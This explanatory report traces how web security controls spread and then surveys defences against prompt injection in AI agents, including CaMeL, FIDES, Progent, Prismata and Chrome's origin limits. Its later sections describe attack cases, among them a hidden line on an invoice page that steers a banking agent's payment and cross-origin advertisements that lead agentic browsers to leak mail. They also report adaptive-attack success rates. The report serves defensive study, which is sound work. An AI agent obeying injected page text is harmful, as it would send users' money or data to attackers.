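Helme's daily crawl of the top million sites is the broadest source on who does the work of deploying security controls. Report URI concludes from ten years of his data that adoption has improved steadily for controls that infrastructure providers can switch on by default, but has lagged for those that need continuing attention from each site. Report URI has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells tools for managing CSP, one of the lagging controls. However, Helme publishes the underlying data, and the difference between the two kinds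 of control is large.

Post-quantum key exchange is one of the controls that spread. When a browser opens an HTTPS connection, it and the server agree on a secret key. Someone who records the traffic today might be able to recover that key later with a powerful enough quantum computer. Post-quantum key exchange should resist this attack. On June 13, 2026, 358,115 sites supported it, or 44% of those that responded. Report URI attributes the growth to Google and Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, because both enabled the method by default.

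Error reporting spread even faster. A header called Report-To tells the browser where to send reports of problems such as failed connections. The number of sites sending it rose from about 12,000 in 2020 to 289,021 in 2026, almost entirely because Cloudflare turned on error logging for its customers. About 97% of those sites direct the reports to the same Cloudflare address. Many site owners may not know the reports exist, so the increase is weak evidence of better security, though it is good evidence of how quickly a provider can spread a header.

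The number of sites using Extended Validation certificates, for which an authority also checks a company's legal identity, fell by 51% to 4,186. Report URI presents this as proof that manual controls fall out of use, but it didn't test other explanations. These certificates cost money and visitors rarely noticed them, so many owners may have decided they weren't worth buying.

Settings within a single control make a better comparison. Of the 252,846 sites that use HSTS, the header that keeps a browser on HTTPS, only 21% meet all the conditions for joining the preload list. Some operators have good reason to hold back, because preloading is hard to reverse. The weak use of DMARC, a setting that tells mail servers what to do with forged email, is harder to justify. Of the 398,597 sites that publish a DMARC record, 51.4% only monitor. Fewer than 1% of sites that set cookies use the special name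 prefixes that make browsers enforce stricter rules on them, although the prefixes are free.

HTTPS adoption is 80.3% in Helme's crawl, well below Web Almanac's 97.3%. Helme counts sites that redirect visitors to HTTPS, which is probably a stricter test, and he uses a different list of sites.

### Who turned on post-quantum encryption?

*Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the provider explanation directly. The team tried to connect to a million websites from 11 places around the world in July 2025, November 2025 and March 2026. Among the 684,494 sites that responded every time, the share using post-quantum key exchange rose from 31% to 49%. The team then estimated who managed each site's encryption, using clues such as who owned its network address and how many other sites shared that address.

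By March 2026, more than 75% of provider-managed sites had the new method, compared with less than 10% of sites that owners managed themselves. Provider-managed sites made up 94% of all adoption, and Cloudflare and Fastly, a similar company, accounted for nearly 70%.

The team also checked whether government deadlines affected adoption. Adoption averaged 32.4% in countries that aimed to finish the transition by 2030 or 2031, compared with 45.7% in countries with later targets. The earlier deadlines don't appear to have caused this gap, which came mainly from how many sites in each country used providers such as Cloudflare. Adoption was similar in the two groups among owner-managed sites (9.6% and 8.4%) and among sites on Cloudflare (93.5% and 94.1%). All the deadlines were still years away, so they may yet have an effect.

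Post-quantum key exchange was also unusually easy to turn on. It added no measurable delay for the median site, and browsers that lacked the new method could still connect using the old one. Providers may have enabled it because it was easy, so their involvement may not be the only reason it spread. The same study found no sites using post-quantum signatures, which certificates will need and which certificate authorities, browsers and servers must all support.

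A provider's default covers only the part of the connection that the provider controls. Cloudflare sits between the visitor and the site's own server, so data passes over two separate connections. *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS* (Haque, Vinberg and colleagues, 2026) cites Cloudflare's own figures, which show post-quantum cryptography in 57.3% of requests from human visitors but on 7.4% of the servers behind Cloudflare. The paper's own scan found support on 816 of the 8,960 web servers it reached (9.1%). A visitor can therefore have a quantum-resistant connection to Cloudflare while the connection from Cloudflare to the site's server still relies on older cryptography.

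### A deadline of 102 days

Events in December 2026 showed how quickly a browser maker can now order a change. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but didn't say which methods were affected.

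The next day, Google gave 102 days' notice that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys, a common type, from March 15, 2027. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Mozilla announced a similar move but set no date, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), a Reuters report. Mozilla said it had no inside information about the discoveries.

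Google didn't explain why it had singled out P-256. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had already inferred from the methods the NSA told organisations to look for that P-256 and similar keys were probably broken or much weaker than believed (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, suggests that Google may instead have been following the NSA's guidance without knowing of a specific weakness. The NSA's approved list has left out P-256 since 2015.

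Individual sites couldn't have solved this problem by themselves. Suppose a bank replaces its certificate with one from an authority that uses a stronger key. An attacker who can forge P-256 signatures can still make a false certificate in the bank's name, and browsers will accept it as long as they trust any P-256 authority. Valsorda notes that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable authority remains, so the bank's customers are protected when their browser stops trusting P-256 authorities.

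The short deadline is feasible mainly because certificates expire quickly and software renews them. In Helme's data, 77.4% of certificates last 90 days or less. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, estimates that about 23% of unexpired certificates depend on a P-256 authority, close to Google's figure of 25%. Hurst also estimates that nearly all of these will expire before March 15. The authority or hosting company can then replace them with certificates signed with a different key, usually without the site owner noticing.

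The work also falls on very few organisations. Only eight of the 43 certificate authority owners in Chrome's programme have P-256 keys, and three of those eight account for almost all the affected certificates. Google's own authority has the most to replace, while Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, isn't affected. Chrome also limited the breakage by not checking the key in a site's own certificate and by exempting private authorities that companies set up for their internal systems.

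The timing is still tight. A 90-day certificate issued on the day of the announcement expires on March 3, but one issued after December 15 would outlast the deadline. An authority that keeps signing with P-256 keys after mid-December will have to replace some certificates early. Authorities use intermediate certificates to sign those of websites. Of the eight owners, SSL.com already had 48 intermediate certificates with stronger keys of the same general kind, while Google's authority had none.

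As of early December 2026, the deadline is more than three months away, and Google has let announced dates slip before, including those for SameSite. The change is a stopgap, because a powerful quantum computer would break the replacement keys too. Google wants authorities to offer quantum-resistant certificates early in 2027. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* that Cloudflare plans to adopt them in 2027.

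The same key type will be harder to replace outside the web. US phone carriers sign caller ID with P-256 keys so that the carrier delivering a call can check the number. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, found that 16 of the system's 19 root certificates use P-256 and remain valid until 2035 or later. The rules have allowed carriers to hold a stronger type of key since September 2025, but a carrier gains nothing from it until every other carrier's equipment can handle the new signatures.

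### The 12-year removal of SHA-1

Browsers took far longer to remove SHA-1, an earlier weak point in certificates. SHA-1 is a hash function, which reduces a file to a short fingerprint, and a certificate authority signs the fingerprint of a certificate. If an attacker could create two certificates with the same fingerprint, the authority's signature on a harmless one would also be valid for a forged one.

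Finding two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash by trial and error should take about 2^80 operations. In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu published a method that needed 2^69, about 2,000 times fewer. According to The Register's *Microsoft plans St Valentine's Day massacre for SHA‑1* (2016), the result was worrying, but the attack still required an enormous amount of computing power.

Official advice came first but had little effect. The US standards agency NIST deprecated SHA-1 for government use in 2010. In 2011 an industry group of browser makers and certificate authorities recommended moving away from it as soon as possible. Three years later many sites still used it, and Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014) announced that Chrome would start penalising them. Chrome 39 showed a minor warning for SHA-1 certificates that were valid beyond the start of 2017. The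 next two versions covered certificates that expired sooner and made the warnings stronger.

Chrome's engineers phased out SHA-1 in stages because disabling MD5, an older hash function, had broken proxy software in businesses and schools. Mozilla had similar trouble with SHA-1 in January 2016. Some Firefox users were behind network appliances that intercepted all their connections and presented their own SHA-1 certificates, so a ban could block all their browsing.

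MozillaWiki's *SHA 1* describes how Mozilla prepared its second attempt at the ban on SHA-1 certificates. Mozilla first used an add-on to test connections to one of its own sites, and found that no appliance had intercepted any of the roughly 2.8 million successful connections. It then limited the ban to publicly trusted authorities and rolled it out to users in steps. By then, only 0.09% of connections in Firefox 50 went to sites with SHA-1 certificates.

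*SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome* (Whalley, 2016) announced that Chrome 56, due at the end of January 2017, would finish removing support for SHA-1, though companies could keep using it internally until 2019. Firefox finished its removal in version 52, about 12 years after the first serious attack on SHA-1.

Chrome's 2014 schedule for phasing out SHA-1 already pointed to January 1, 2017. A 2015 paper then estimated that an attacker could break SHA-1 with $75,000 of computing, and The Register credits it with finally making the industry act. The estimate came too late to have started the process, but it may have kept the date from slipping.

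The 12 years for SHA-1 and the 102 days for P-256 aren't directly comparable, because the first count starts with an attack and the second with an announcement. From Chrome's first announcement to the planned cutoff, SHA-1 took about 29 months and P-256 should take just over three months. If the count starts in 2015, when the NSA dropped P-256, the P-256 change will also have taken more than 11 years.

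Shorter certificate lifetimes probably explain much of the difference between 29 months and three. In 2014 Chrome had to plan for certificates that would remain valid for more than two years, and many administrators still replaced them by hand. Let's Encrypt and Google's authority have since made automatic renewal normal. This lets browsers retire a weak key in about the time a certificate lasts, although neither organization built automatic renewal to remove P-256.

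### Third-party cookies

Google controlled the most widely used browser and still failed to remove third-party cookies, which advertising companies use to track people across websites. Google announced plans in January 2020 to phase them out within two years. Apple, which depends far less on web advertising, blocked them by default in Safari the same year.

Advertising companies and publishers objected that without third-party cookies they would lose the data they used to target and price ads, while Google could still collect data from people using its own services. Google set the rule as the browser's maker and was also the largest seller of online advertising. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation in 2021, and in 2022 it accepted binding commitments from Google not to remove the cookies until the regulator's competition concerns were settled.

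Google postponed removing third-party cookies from Chrome several times while it developed replacement tools for advertisers, many of whom considered the tools inadequate. In 2024 it blocked the cookies for 1% of Chrome users as a test, then proposed letting users choose instead. In 2025 it dropped that plan too and kept the cookies.

SameSite had also burdened advertisers, but they could keep working as before if they labelled their cookies None. The removal plan gave them no such option. It was also a privacy measure that would mainly have ended a business practice, so it is an imperfect guide to security fixes. But it shows that a dominant browser maker can have less power to force a change when the change might also help its other businesses.

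### Two withdrawn defences

HTTP public key pinning let a site specify which keys browsers should accept for it on later visits. This protected visitors if a certificate authority gave someone else a certificate for the site. But an operator who lost those keys would lock out returning visitors until the instruction expired, which could take weeks. An attacker who briefly took over a site could also lock visitors out by pinning their own key. Few sites took the risk, and Google removed the feature from Chrome.

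Browser makers came to rely instead on Certificate Transparency, in which certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. This moved most of the work from individual websites to a few dozen authorities, and a site owner's mistake no longer made the site unreachable.

XSS Auditor, Chrome's filter for injected scripts, avoided these adoption problems because it was on by default. But it relied on heuristics to identify malicious scripts, and Google withdrew it after they proved unreliable.

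### Accelerators ranked by the evidence

None of these changes was a controlled experiment, so the confidence levels below are judgments. Causes rank higher if they recur in several cases and someone has measured them.

1. A browser maker or provider does the work for everyone. Post-quantum key exchange is the best-measured case, and the SameSite default and free certificates through hosting companies followed the same pattern. Confidence is high, although providers tend to choose changes that are easy to make.

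2. The change breaks little, and the people it affects can repair the damage or opt out. SameSite had the None label, and Chrome's warnings about HTTP sites let users continue. The local network rule stalled while it depended on updates to old devices. Confidence is fairly high, but researchers have measured breakage in different ways, so nobody can say how much is too much.

3. Software can replace the old component automatically. Let's Encrypt showed this for HTTPS, where automation and free certificates arrived together and their effects are hard to separate. Confidence is moderate. The P-256 deadline will be a more direct test in March 2027.

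4. A dominant vendor sets a date and enforces it. Chrome did so with SHA-1 after years in which recommendations had achieved little. Confidence is moderate, because the same company failed with third-party cookies.

5. An attack becomes cheap or alarming. Spectre hastened Site Isolation. Confidence is fairly low, since Google had already begun that work and Chrome's SHA-1 schedule came before the $75,000 estimate.

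6. A government sets a deadline. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found no sign that earlier national targets had sped up post-quantum encryption. Confidence that such deadlines speed up the web as a whole is low, although the NSA's warning may have prompted Chrome's decision on P-256 within a day.

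## What would a platform-level defence against prompt injection consist of?

The web's fastest security changes came when a few companies made them on everyone else's behalf. Browser makers and agent developers could do the same for prompt injection, and researchers have proposed several different designs for them to choose from.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent that is signed in to the firm's bank to pay an electrician's $480 invoice, which is on a web page. An attacker has hidden a line on that page telling the agent to send the money to a different account. Some defences try to keep the model from obeying that line. Others assume that it will sometimes obey, and limit the resulting harm.

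### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to follow its user's instructions rather than those it finds on a page. They can also mark which text in the prompt came from outside, or add a filter, usually a smaller model that scans each page for likely attacks. None of these measures changes what the agent can do, so if the model follows the hidden line anyway, the attacker still gets the money.

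Such defences look strong in tests that use a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker keeps revising to beat a particular defence. These attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Two of the 12 mainly defend against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers out of a model. The table covers eight of the others.

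| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
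| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On selected scenarios, the participants between them beat every defence, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. All these attackers could try again after each failure, and the automated ones had plenty of computing power, so the rates don't predict how often a single casual attempt would work. The rates also come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

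*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more limited automated attacker, which had six rounds of revision and learned only whether its attempts had succeeded. Its success rate against GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, still reached 28% with PIGuard in place, compared with 0% for a fixed attack. PIGuard and Protect AI's filter also cut completion of ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed.

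The invoice is a hard case for a filter because the manager hasn't said which account to pay. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. For example, "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt" specifies the action but leaves the amount and the payee to the file. A request to do everything on an online to-do list leaves even the action open. With PIGuard running on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified everything and 54.2% where the user had left the action open. A malicious payment can look like an ordinary item on a to-do list, and new bank details on an invoice look like something an electrician might write.

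Training does help. The fixed attack worked only 0.3% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. But a low success rate per attempt doesn't protect much against an attacker who can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence, since they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

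### Separating the plan from the page

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outside text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them as named variables. The privileged model can therefore order a payment to "the account number from the invoice" without reading the number or the text around it.

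The hidden line now reaches only a model that cannot pay anyone, but it might still cause that model to report the attacker's account number as the electrician's. The software would then put that number into the payment, and the privileged model could not detect the substitution. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, separating the models protects the choice of actions but not the data used in them.

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses this gap. Willison welcomed it as a fix for a flaw in the two-model pattern. It would handle the invoice as follows:

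1. The privileged model reads only the manager's request and writes a short program: open the invoice, extract the amount and account number, make the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the quarantined model to extract the two values.
3. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before the payment, a policy checks the tags and either allows or refuses the action.

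The hidden line can't add a second payment, because the program was complete before anyone opened the page. Whether it can change the payee depends on the policy. A strict policy would accept an account number only if it came from the manager or the firm's list of saved payees. The attacker's number came from the page, so the interpreter would reject it or prompt the manager. But the electrician's real number may also appear only on the page. If the firm relaxes the policy to allow payments to new suppliers without the manager's approval, the interpreter would accept the attacker's number too.

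Much of the testing in this field uses AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text for which developers are billed. CaMeL's designers also found ways to leak information past it, such as an attacker learning something about private data from whether the program stopped with an error. CaMeL does not stop attacks that only change the agent's answer to its user, for example by making it summarise the invoice falsely.

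Later tests suggest that CaMeL causes a larger loss of usefulness. Ma and colleagues found it the most effective of ten defences, but on four of their five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. Two of the filters they tested lost a quarter to a half of the tasks on every model, so CaMeL must have lost at least as many on those four. Most of the models were small, and small models may be worse at writing a complete plan in advance.

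### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system in which the agent chooses one step at a time instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. Software labels all the data the agent handles as trusted or untrusted, and as secret or public. It puts untrusted text into variables, so the planning model at first gets only the variable's name. The model can open the variable, but its context then counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks serious actions such as payments.

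The planning model can get information from untrusted text without reading it. It has a quarantined model answer a narrow question, such as whether an invoice is overdue, and restricts the answer to yes or no. An attacker might falsify the answer but couldn't fit an instruction into it.

In AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. FIDES allowed 21 with its policies turned off, so hiding text in variables stopped most of the attacks by itself. Those 21 succeeded because the model could still read a variable's contents and then act. The policies prevent this, and no attacks succeeded with them on. A simpler version that never let the model read the variables allowed no attacks even without policies, but it completed fewer tasks.

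FIDES reduced task completion most in tasks like the invoice. An ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks, while FIDES with its policies on completed 52.5%. Many of the failures were intentional, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is built to refuse. A stronger OpenAI model, o1, used the variables better and completed more tasks overall.

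Even so, the policies in this test wouldn't necessarily have protected the electrician's payment. They mainly checked whether untrusted text had influenced the choice of action, and didn't require every detail of the action to be trusted. The planning model could pass the invoice's account number to the bank in a variable without reading the invoice, and that number could be the attacker's. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could also require the details to be trusted, which would bring back the problem of the new supplier.

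The same trade-off appears in a catalogue of secure agent designs by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. The researchers write in their summary that the designs deliberately prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*).

### Agents that click

CaMeL and FIDES work best when each tool has a clear meaning. For example, a policy can restrict who receives money through a tool called "send payment". An agent that operates a computer through its screen has much vaguer tools. A click at one position might approve a payment, close a window or delete an invoice, depending on what is on the screen.

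The agent also can't predict what the screen will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) therefore had the planning model write a branch for every situation it could anticipate, such as a cookie notice or a login page. The average plan had 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for AgentDojo. About half of its steps were fallbacks that never ran.

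The team tested the defence on OSWorld, a set of tasks in real desktop programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 109 automatically scored tasks without the defence. With it, the agent completed 62 of them (57%) within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. Reaching 57% in practice would require a way to identify the successful attempt, and an agent can't safely repeat some actions, such as paying an invoice. The CaMeL version used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used about 30 times as many, because it called the planning model again at every step.

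Attackers could not add actions to these plans, but they could influence which branch the agent took, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one test, an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice led the agent to a malicious site, because the plan already said to click on cookie notices. The two extra checks the team tried could not reliably stop such attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, also accepts that outside data can select a branch of the plan but can't create one. In the invoice example, a plan that included the step "if the supplier's bank details have changed, use the new ones" would let an attacker substitute their own bank details.

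### Chrome's boundaries between sites

Chrome's design lets the planning model read web pages and adds other controls around it. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, acknowledges that this model is "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection. Google trains the model to resist these attacks, and a filter checks every page while the agent works.

The browser also limits which origins the agent can use for each task. The agent may read from one set and click and type only in another. A separate component that never receives web content decides which origins are relevant. For the invoice, the agent could read the electrician's site and act on the bank's, but it couldn't open the manager's webmail. Chrome wouldn't pass the model the text of a framed advertisement from an unrelated origin. Chrome also checks addresses that the model writes, because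 an address can carry stolen data to an attacker's server.

This would stop an attacker who wanted the manager's email, but not necessarily one who wanted the $480, because the false payment takes place on the bank's site, where the agent has permission to act. The first version was even weaker because it tracked only the origins where the agent could act, not the read-only set.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action before the browser carries it out. It receives a description of the action but no page content, so the hidden line can't reach it directly. It would probably veto an attempt to change the manager's password, which has nothing to do with an invoice. A payment of $480 is harder to judge. The Critic has the manager's request to pay an electrician, but unless it has also been given the electrician's account number, it has nothing to compare the attacker's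 number with.

Chrome's last control is to have the agent ask the user before it opens a banking site, signs in with a saved password, or completes a purchase or payment. Chrome checks banking sites against a fixed list, but it relies partly on a model to recognise other sensitive actions, and Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause". The user also has to notice if the account number is wrong, which means checking it against something other than the page. Costa and colleagues warn that people who see many approval requests start approving them out of habit.

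Parker gives no success rates for these layers. Google measures them internally with automated systems that build malicious sites and attack the agent, and it offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for finding serious breaches.

### Boundaries within a page

Origins are too coarse to separate a page owner's content from other people's content on the same page. A product page and its reviews normally come from the same origin, so Chrome's origin sets treat them alike. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes a defence that divides up the page itself.

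A web page is a tree of nested elements. A "Pay" button might sit inside a form, inside an invoice panel, inside the page. For each button, link or field, Prismata gives a model the user's task and the chain of elements leading to that item, and asks whether the task needs the item. The model doesn't receive the rest of the page, so a hidden line in the comments can't influence its decision about the "Pay" button.

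Prismata also labels each part of the page by who wrote it, working from the outermost element inwards and settling each layer's label before revealing the next. A heading such as "Comments" marks everything beneath it as users' text, and nothing in that section can raise its own level of trust. Ordinary software then removes text the task doesn't need, makes other untrusted text read-only, and disables buttons outside the task.

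Prismata would probably delete the hidden line before the agent read the page if the attacker had written it in a comment below the invoice. But if the attacker had altered the invoice itself, the agent would still read the false account number, because it has to read the invoice to pay it. Villa and Tan exclude attacks that stay within what the task permits, such as fake reviews that influence a purchase.

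The design relies on untrusted text rarely appearing between the top of the page and a clickable item. To check this, the researchers used language models to label 5,664 pages and found 90,408 pieces of untrusted content. Only 1.2% of these contained a clickable item, and a heading or similar clue came first in all but about 0.1% of the total.

They then tested the defence on copies of real kinds of websites, including a shop and a forum, using three types of malicious pop-up.

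| | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 29.9% | 26.6% |

In a smaller test of adaptive attacks on 20 tasks, none succeeded with Prismata on, compared with 65% to 100% without it. The team also ran WASP, a separate set of attacks, but at most one in 21 worked even on the undefended agent, so the results are weak evidence about the defence. Most of the evidence therefore concerns pop-ups, which are easier to separate from a page than an altered invoice. Prismata also handles only text, so an agent that looks at screenshots could still follow instructions in an image.

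The agent completed only slightly fewer tasks, but it became slower and more expensive. Model costs for the 20 tasks rose from $1.11 to $1.62, even though Prismata reused many of its earlier labels. Total time on model requests rose about two and a half times, although some requests ran in parallel.

### Adaptive attacks on structural defences

The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested all relied on a model, a prompt or a filter to recognise or resist an attack. Defences that control actions from outside the model might hold up better, because persuading the model would not be enough for an attack to succeed. But Narisetty and colleagues pointed out in June 2026 that most of the evidence for these defences also came from fixed attacks, and that nobody had put them all through a common adaptive test.

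They tested one defence, Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of rules. For the invoice, the rules might allow a single payment to a named supplier. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can loosen them as the task proceeds, so the researchers designed an attack to make the model's rules too permissive.

| AgentDojo tasks | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
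|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the fixed one, but this is weak evidence that Progent is robust. The researchers tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on eight user tasks from each group, with one attack they wrote by hand. They suspect that disguising the malicious request to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to act on it. The office tasks provide no evidence about Progent, since the agent ignored those attacks even with no defence in place.

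Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a model.

Ma and colleagues' larger study supports the same cautious conclusion. On GPT-4o-mini, their adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% with Progent. Progent reduced ordinary task completion by at most seven percentage points on the models they tested. When users did not specify the action to take, the attack succeeded at most 11% of the time against Progent and two other structural defences. However, their attacker was much weaker than the 500 people in the earlier contest.

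By contrast, *INFUSE* (2026) found that neither Progent nor the central idea of CaMeL measurably improved security across five models when adapted to agents that type commands into a computer's shell. The only added defence that helped was a change to the model itself. The results for Progent and CaMeL apply only to these adaptations, not to the full systems, but they fit what Foerster and colleagues found with clicks. It is much harder to write a rule for a general-purpose command than for a payment tool.

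### Web counterparts and who must act

| Agent defence | Nearest web counterpart | What it costs the user | Who must deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | None close | Little | Model developer |
| Filters | XSS filters in Internet Explorer and Chrome | Tasks that need text the filter removes | Agent developer or browser maker |
| Two-model pattern | Site Isolation | Tasks where the next step depends on the page | Agent developer, by rebuilding the agent |
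| CaMeL | Parameterised database queries, Trusted Types | The same tasks, and more tokens | Agent developer, plus someone to write policies |
| FIDES | SameSite | Serious actions after reading untrusted text | Agent developer, plus someone to label data |
| Progent | CSP allowlist | Actions that the rules fail to foresee | Agent developer or the company running the agent |
| Chrome's origin sets | Same-origin policy, Site Isolation | Tasks that need an unexpected site | Browser maker |
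| User confirmation | Chrome's local network prompt | Time and attention | Browser maker or agent developer |
| Prismata | Sandboxed frames, CSP | Slower, more expensive tasks | Browser maker or agent developer |

Parameterised queries are the standard fix for SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with blanks in it, then supplies the user's text separately, so the text can fill a blank but can't become part of the command. CaMeL's plan treats the invoice the same way. CaMeL's tags work more like Trusted Types, which keeps unchecked text away from dangerous browser functions. FIDES resembles SameSite because both withhold authority depending on what caused a request. Chrome doesn't send the bank's cookie when another site submits the form, and FIDES blocks a payment that untrusted text may have prompted.

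Narisetty and colleagues conclude from the older cases that "detection lost and structure won". That fairly describes SQL injection. Browsers' XSS filters did fail, but most sites still don't have a Content Security Policy (CSP) strict enough to replace them, because somebody has to write one for each site.

Agent defences divide in a similar way. None of the designs in the table require work from website owners, which removes the obstacle that held back CSP. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) says a company can use CaMeL without retraining the model or having access to its internals, although Narisetty and colleagues class CaMeL as requiring a rewrite of the agent. Progent, by contrast, can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools.

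The remaining work is to write the policies and label data correctly. The developer of a widely used agent could write one rule requiring the account number for any payment to come from a saved payee or from the user, and turn it on for everybody. A company that connects the agent to its own purchasing system would have to decide for itself which records to trust and which actions need approval. Even careful rules depend on correct labels. If the office manager copies the text of the invoice into the request, most of these systems will treat the attacker's account number as the manager's instruction.

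## How far had agent defences got by the end of 2026?

By December 2026 companies had put the first boundaries around agents, but no boundary had become standard across products. The newest models were much harder to fool in published tests, mostly because the models themselves had improved.

Prompt injection got its name in 2022, but agents are mainly exposed to its indirect form, which Greshake and colleagues described in *Not What You've Signed Up For* in 2023. They attacked real applications, so 2023 is the fairer starting point for a comparison with the browser cases. Willison proposed a defensive design, the two-model pattern, the same year. In web security, getting from an attack to a defensive design took about ten years for XSS and 15 for CSRF.

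Products with boundaries followed in 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published in July, describes an agent that runs code in a terminal with limited network access. If an attacker takes over the terminal through an injected instruction, the limit leaves fewer places to send stolen data. Google described Chrome's origin limits in December 2025, and in late January 2026 it released Auto Browse, which lets its Gemini model act on web pages.

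The table keeps separate dates for browsers, coding agents and tool protocols. The protocol is WebMCP, through which websites offer tools to agents.

| Milestone | Agentic browsers | Coding agents | Tool protocols (WebMCP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack described | 2023 | 2023 | By November 2025 |
| Defence specified | 2023 (two-model pattern); 2025 (Chrome's origin sets) | 2023 (two-model pattern) | By June 2026, as a draft |
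| First shipped | January 2026, in Chrome | July 2025, in ChatGPT agent | June 2026, as a trial |
| On by default | In some products, with different boundaries | In ChatGPT agent; overall share unknown | No |
| Near-universal | No | Unknown | No |

Chrome's origin limits apply automatically to everyone who uses Auto Browse. The fourth milestone is therefore arguably complete within Chrome, but not across agentic browsers, which differ too much in what they let an agent read and do.

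### Seven agentic browsers

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) measured those differences. The two University of Washington researchers tested seven products by hand in late January and early February 2026. They built simple pages on two domains, some of which embedded a frame from the other domain, and asked each agent to summarise the pages or type into them. They assumed that some prompt injection would eventually work, and wanted to know what the browser would still prevent.

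| Product | Reads frames from other origins | Types into a page when the user asks | Reads a password shown as dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, through Auto Browse | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only by switching to Agent Mode | No |
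| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The first four rows combine the two abilities that an attacker needs. Suppose a webmail page contains an advertisement from another origin, with a hidden instruction and a form inside it. When the user asks the agent to summarise the page, the agent reads the mail and the advertisement together, follows the instruction, and types its summary into the advertiser's form, which submits automatically. In an ordinary browser, the same-origin policy would stop the advertisement from reading the mail.

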